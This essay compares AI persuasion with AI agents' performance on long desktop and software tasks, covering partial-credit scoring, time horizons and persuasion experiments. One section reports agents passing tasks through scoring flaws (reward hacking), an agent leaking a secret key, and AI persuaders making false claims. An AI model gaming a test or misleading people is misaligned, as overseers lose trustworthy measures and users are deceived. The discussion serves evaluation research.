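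How long persuasion needs to last depends on its purpose. If a campaign talks to voters a week before an election, the effect needs to last only a week. If a public health agency wants people to keep taking a medicine, it needs to last much longer. Durability is less of a problem for agents because a repaired program normally stays repaired, although evaluators rarely check months later whether anybody still uses it.

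### Partial credit for agents

Evaluators can score agents more like persuaders by giving them credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, does this for 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It must find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges, look up an employee's details in a previous report and react to a message that arrives halfway through.

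Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests agents on 82 of the tasks, gives formulas for the two scores. If *s* is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all *s*) ÷ N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) ÷ N

The last column of the next table, calculated from the other two, shows the average credit each model earned on the tasks it didn't finish. Only the first three models could send several actions at once.

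| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 scores 2.7 times as high with partial credit as it does when only finished tasks count. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but 5 points behind on finished tasks. GPT-5.5 differs from Opus 4.8 mainly in finishing fewer tasks, since the two get about as far on the tasks that each leaves unfinished.

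The agents still perform worse than people. Two annotators worked through every task as part of the quality checks, and the developers removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. The implied human standard is therefore close to 100%, similar to that for the office tasks in TheAgentCompany. Partial credit would raise real people's scores too, so measuring the gap between AI and people would require human partial scores.

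The scoring rule has its largest effect on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake fails the task. It would finish 37% of 100-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 needed about 318 steps per task when it made one tool call at a time. A persuader's score doesn't drop this sharply, because one weak message in a six-turn conversation may reduce the attitude change by a point or two without cancelling the effect of the other messages.

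Real agents can go back and fix a mistake, which should make the decline gentler than in that calculation. But these agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison finished a task longer than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks. The agents could operate the software, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working and guessed when they should have asked the user.

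Scoring the two fields differently is defensible. Small shifts in opinion add up across a population, because a campaign that moves many people slightly will change some of their decisions, whereas two half-finished expense claims don't add up to one reimbursement. Still, a person can often finish what an agent started, so an agent that completes 55% of a task may save time if the unfinished part is easy to find. If the error is somewhere among 300 steps, checking may take longer than redoing the work.

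### Cheating, carelessness and false claims

Automatic scoring can be too generous as well as too strict. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route between several places. If the scoring software checks only the places, an agent can pass with a driving route. In another case, an agent published a software project as requested but included a secret access key that anyone who could view the project could have used. A check for whether the project had been published would pass this work even though a careful colleague would reject it.

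METR found that judging the whole piece of work lowers agents' results substantially. Partial credit raises them, so "fairer scoring" can either raise or lower agents' results.

Agents also sometimes pass a task without doing it by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious attempts with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review these attempts and agree on any changes to the scores. How evaluators count such attempts can greatly affect an agent's time horizon. For example, if an agent completes half of all 12-hour tasks honestly and passes another 15% by cheating, its success rate on those tasks is 50% if the cheating counts as failure and 65% if it counts as success.

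| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 12 hours |
| Leave them out | 59% | about 22 hours |
| Count them as passes | 65% | about 34 hours |

The calculation uses a success curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes that cheating changes the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. With a curve this shallow, a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of nearly three.

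Persuasion studies have a similar problem, because attitude scores count a change of opinion the same whether true or false claims produced it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A strict reviewer might fail any conversation that contained a false claim. Suppose 95% of claims are accurate on both sides and errors occur independently. An AI that makes 37 claims per conversation would pass about 15% of the time, whereas a human debater who makes three would pass about 86% of the time.

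The 95% figure is invented, and a reviewer could reasonably consider the share of false claims instead of requiring every claim to be true. But pass-or-fail scoring is harsh on agents for the same reason, since they do many things in one attempt and any of them can go wrong. Judging truthfulness by the same kind of rule could eliminate AI persuaders' lead over people.

### Software tasks as short as a conversation

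Claude Opus 4.6 is the easiest model to compare on tasks of similar length, because it raised donations in 10-minute chats and also has a measured time horizon. Putting its 50% and 80% horizons into the success formula gives a 93% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person 10 minutes and 91% on one that takes 15.

These rates come from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, not from direct observation, and Opus 4.6 failed some tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimates are still fairly robust. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) corrected for errors in the human times, used only its private tasks, and got a 50% horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. That horizon corresponds to success rates of 95% on 10-minute tasks and 93% on 15-minute tasks. Disputes about the horizon mostly concern long tasks and barely affect the estimates for short ones.

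People don't always succeed at short tasks either. METR's professional testers succeeded on only about half of one-hour tasks but almost all four-second ones, according to Epoch AI. A curve of the same shape through those two points would put their success rate on 12-minute tasks at roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. This estimate is rough, and METR's pay scheme may have lowered it. Even so, Opus 4.6 probably outperformed these professionals on software tasks as short as a persuasion conversation, just as it outperformed the canvassers at raising money.

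The balance was different for GPT-4, for which 10 minutes was already a long task. METR estimates its horizon at 3.5 minutes for one version and 3.6 for another. The GPT-4 figures below assume that its 50% horizon was four to six times its 80% horizon, as was typical for the models in METR's 2025 paper.

| Model | 10-minute software tasks | 15-minute software tasks | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
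| GPT-4 (2023) | 26–31% | 19–24% | Ahead of lay debaters when given personal data; close to political consultants arguing for their own side |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 93% | 91% | Raised about three times as much as professional canvassers |

Even if GPT-4's time horizon was 6.9 minutes, the top of its 95% interval, it would have completed well under half of 10-minute tasks. So the gap between persuasion and agency in 2023 and 2024 remains when the tasks are equally long. GPT-4 came close to professionals at writing a persuasive message but completed perhaps a third as many short software tasks as METR's professionals did. The lay debaters are less useful for this comparison because most of them presumably couldn't have done the software tasks.

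By early 2026, that gap had closed on short software tasks, but it may not have closed elsewhere. Follow-up research by METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require seeing and using a screen. That ratio comes from older models and may have changed. If it still held for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon on these tasks would be only 7 to 18 minutes, and it would succeed about half the time on a task as long as a persuasion conversation.

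Desktop benchmarks don't settle the question either. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%, compared with 72% for computer science students. On the newer set, the best models finish less than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes. A 14-minute task falls between the two, and an agent's chances probably depend more on how much hidden information it has to track than on a difference of a few minutes.

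The persuasion conversations were also unusually self-contained. The AI needed to know only the stance, the person's replies and a lot of general facts. Many equally short tasks require more context, which can make them much harder for an AI. In Epoch AI's example, an AI can write a good email reply in seconds, but it may not know whether its user wants the job on offer or has a free afternoon to discuss it.

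The time horizon also depends on the required success rate. If a task is worth delegating only when the agent succeeds 95% of the time, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon shrinks to about 5 minutes on METR's standard curve, which is shorter than either kind of persuasion conversation. METR warns that the curve isn't reliable at such high success rates, so the 5-minute figure is only a rough estimate. But it helps explain why a model with a 12-hour horizon can still need supervision on short jobs.

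### Persuasion that lasts longer than a conversation

AI's lead in persuasion looks less secure when the task is longer. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the same pair talked through ten questions in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began about 13 points ahead of the paid human persuaders. Its success then fell by about one point per question while theirs stayed flat, which would leave a lead of about 4 points on the tenth. DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead and declined almost as fast.

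Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude had to argue for the wrong answer, where its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the drop was under half a point and could have been due to chance. Quiz takers seem to have learned not to trust it. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

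Claude's style may have contributed, since a rhetorical habit that works once may sound like a sales technique by the eighth question. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated rhetorical habits in the conversations, and it found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for people. The researchers treat this result cautiously because a language model did the counting.

The experiment required every persuader to mislead the quiz taker on about half of the questions, which made it hard to keep the quiz taker's trust. An AI that could choose when to be honest might keep its lead for longer. A ten-question quiz is also a poor substitute for a relationship, and the experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is an old model.

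In the debt-collection trial, which covered a longer period, the lender's AI caller also fell further behind human callers over four days of calls. That caller was scripted, so we can learn little from it about current language models. Still, in both experiments AI did worse relative to people as contact continued, for reasons that wouldn't show up in a single conversation.

Meta's Cicero is an example of AI doing well at persuasion over a longer task. To win its Diplomacy tournament, it had to keep other players cooperating over whole games, while they could see whether it kept its promises. But Meta built it only for Diplomacy, and its planning also helped it win.

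Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain AI's effect or make it grow. This matters more because the effect they found faded quickly, so a campaign that wants lasting change may have to talk to the same people several times. Human persuaders may also benefit more from a longer relationship than the study's text chats suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier field experiments which found that canvassers could durably change political attitudes through extended doorstep conversations.

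It is hard to get someone to talk for even 14 minutes without paying them to take a survey. A campaign that runs for weeks must find people willing to talk, remember what they said, decide when to contact them again and avoid contradicting itself. These are agent tasks, and they can fail in the same ways as desktop tasks. An AI that forgets a voter's main objection between the first conversation and the third will be less persuasive, however good its individual messages are.
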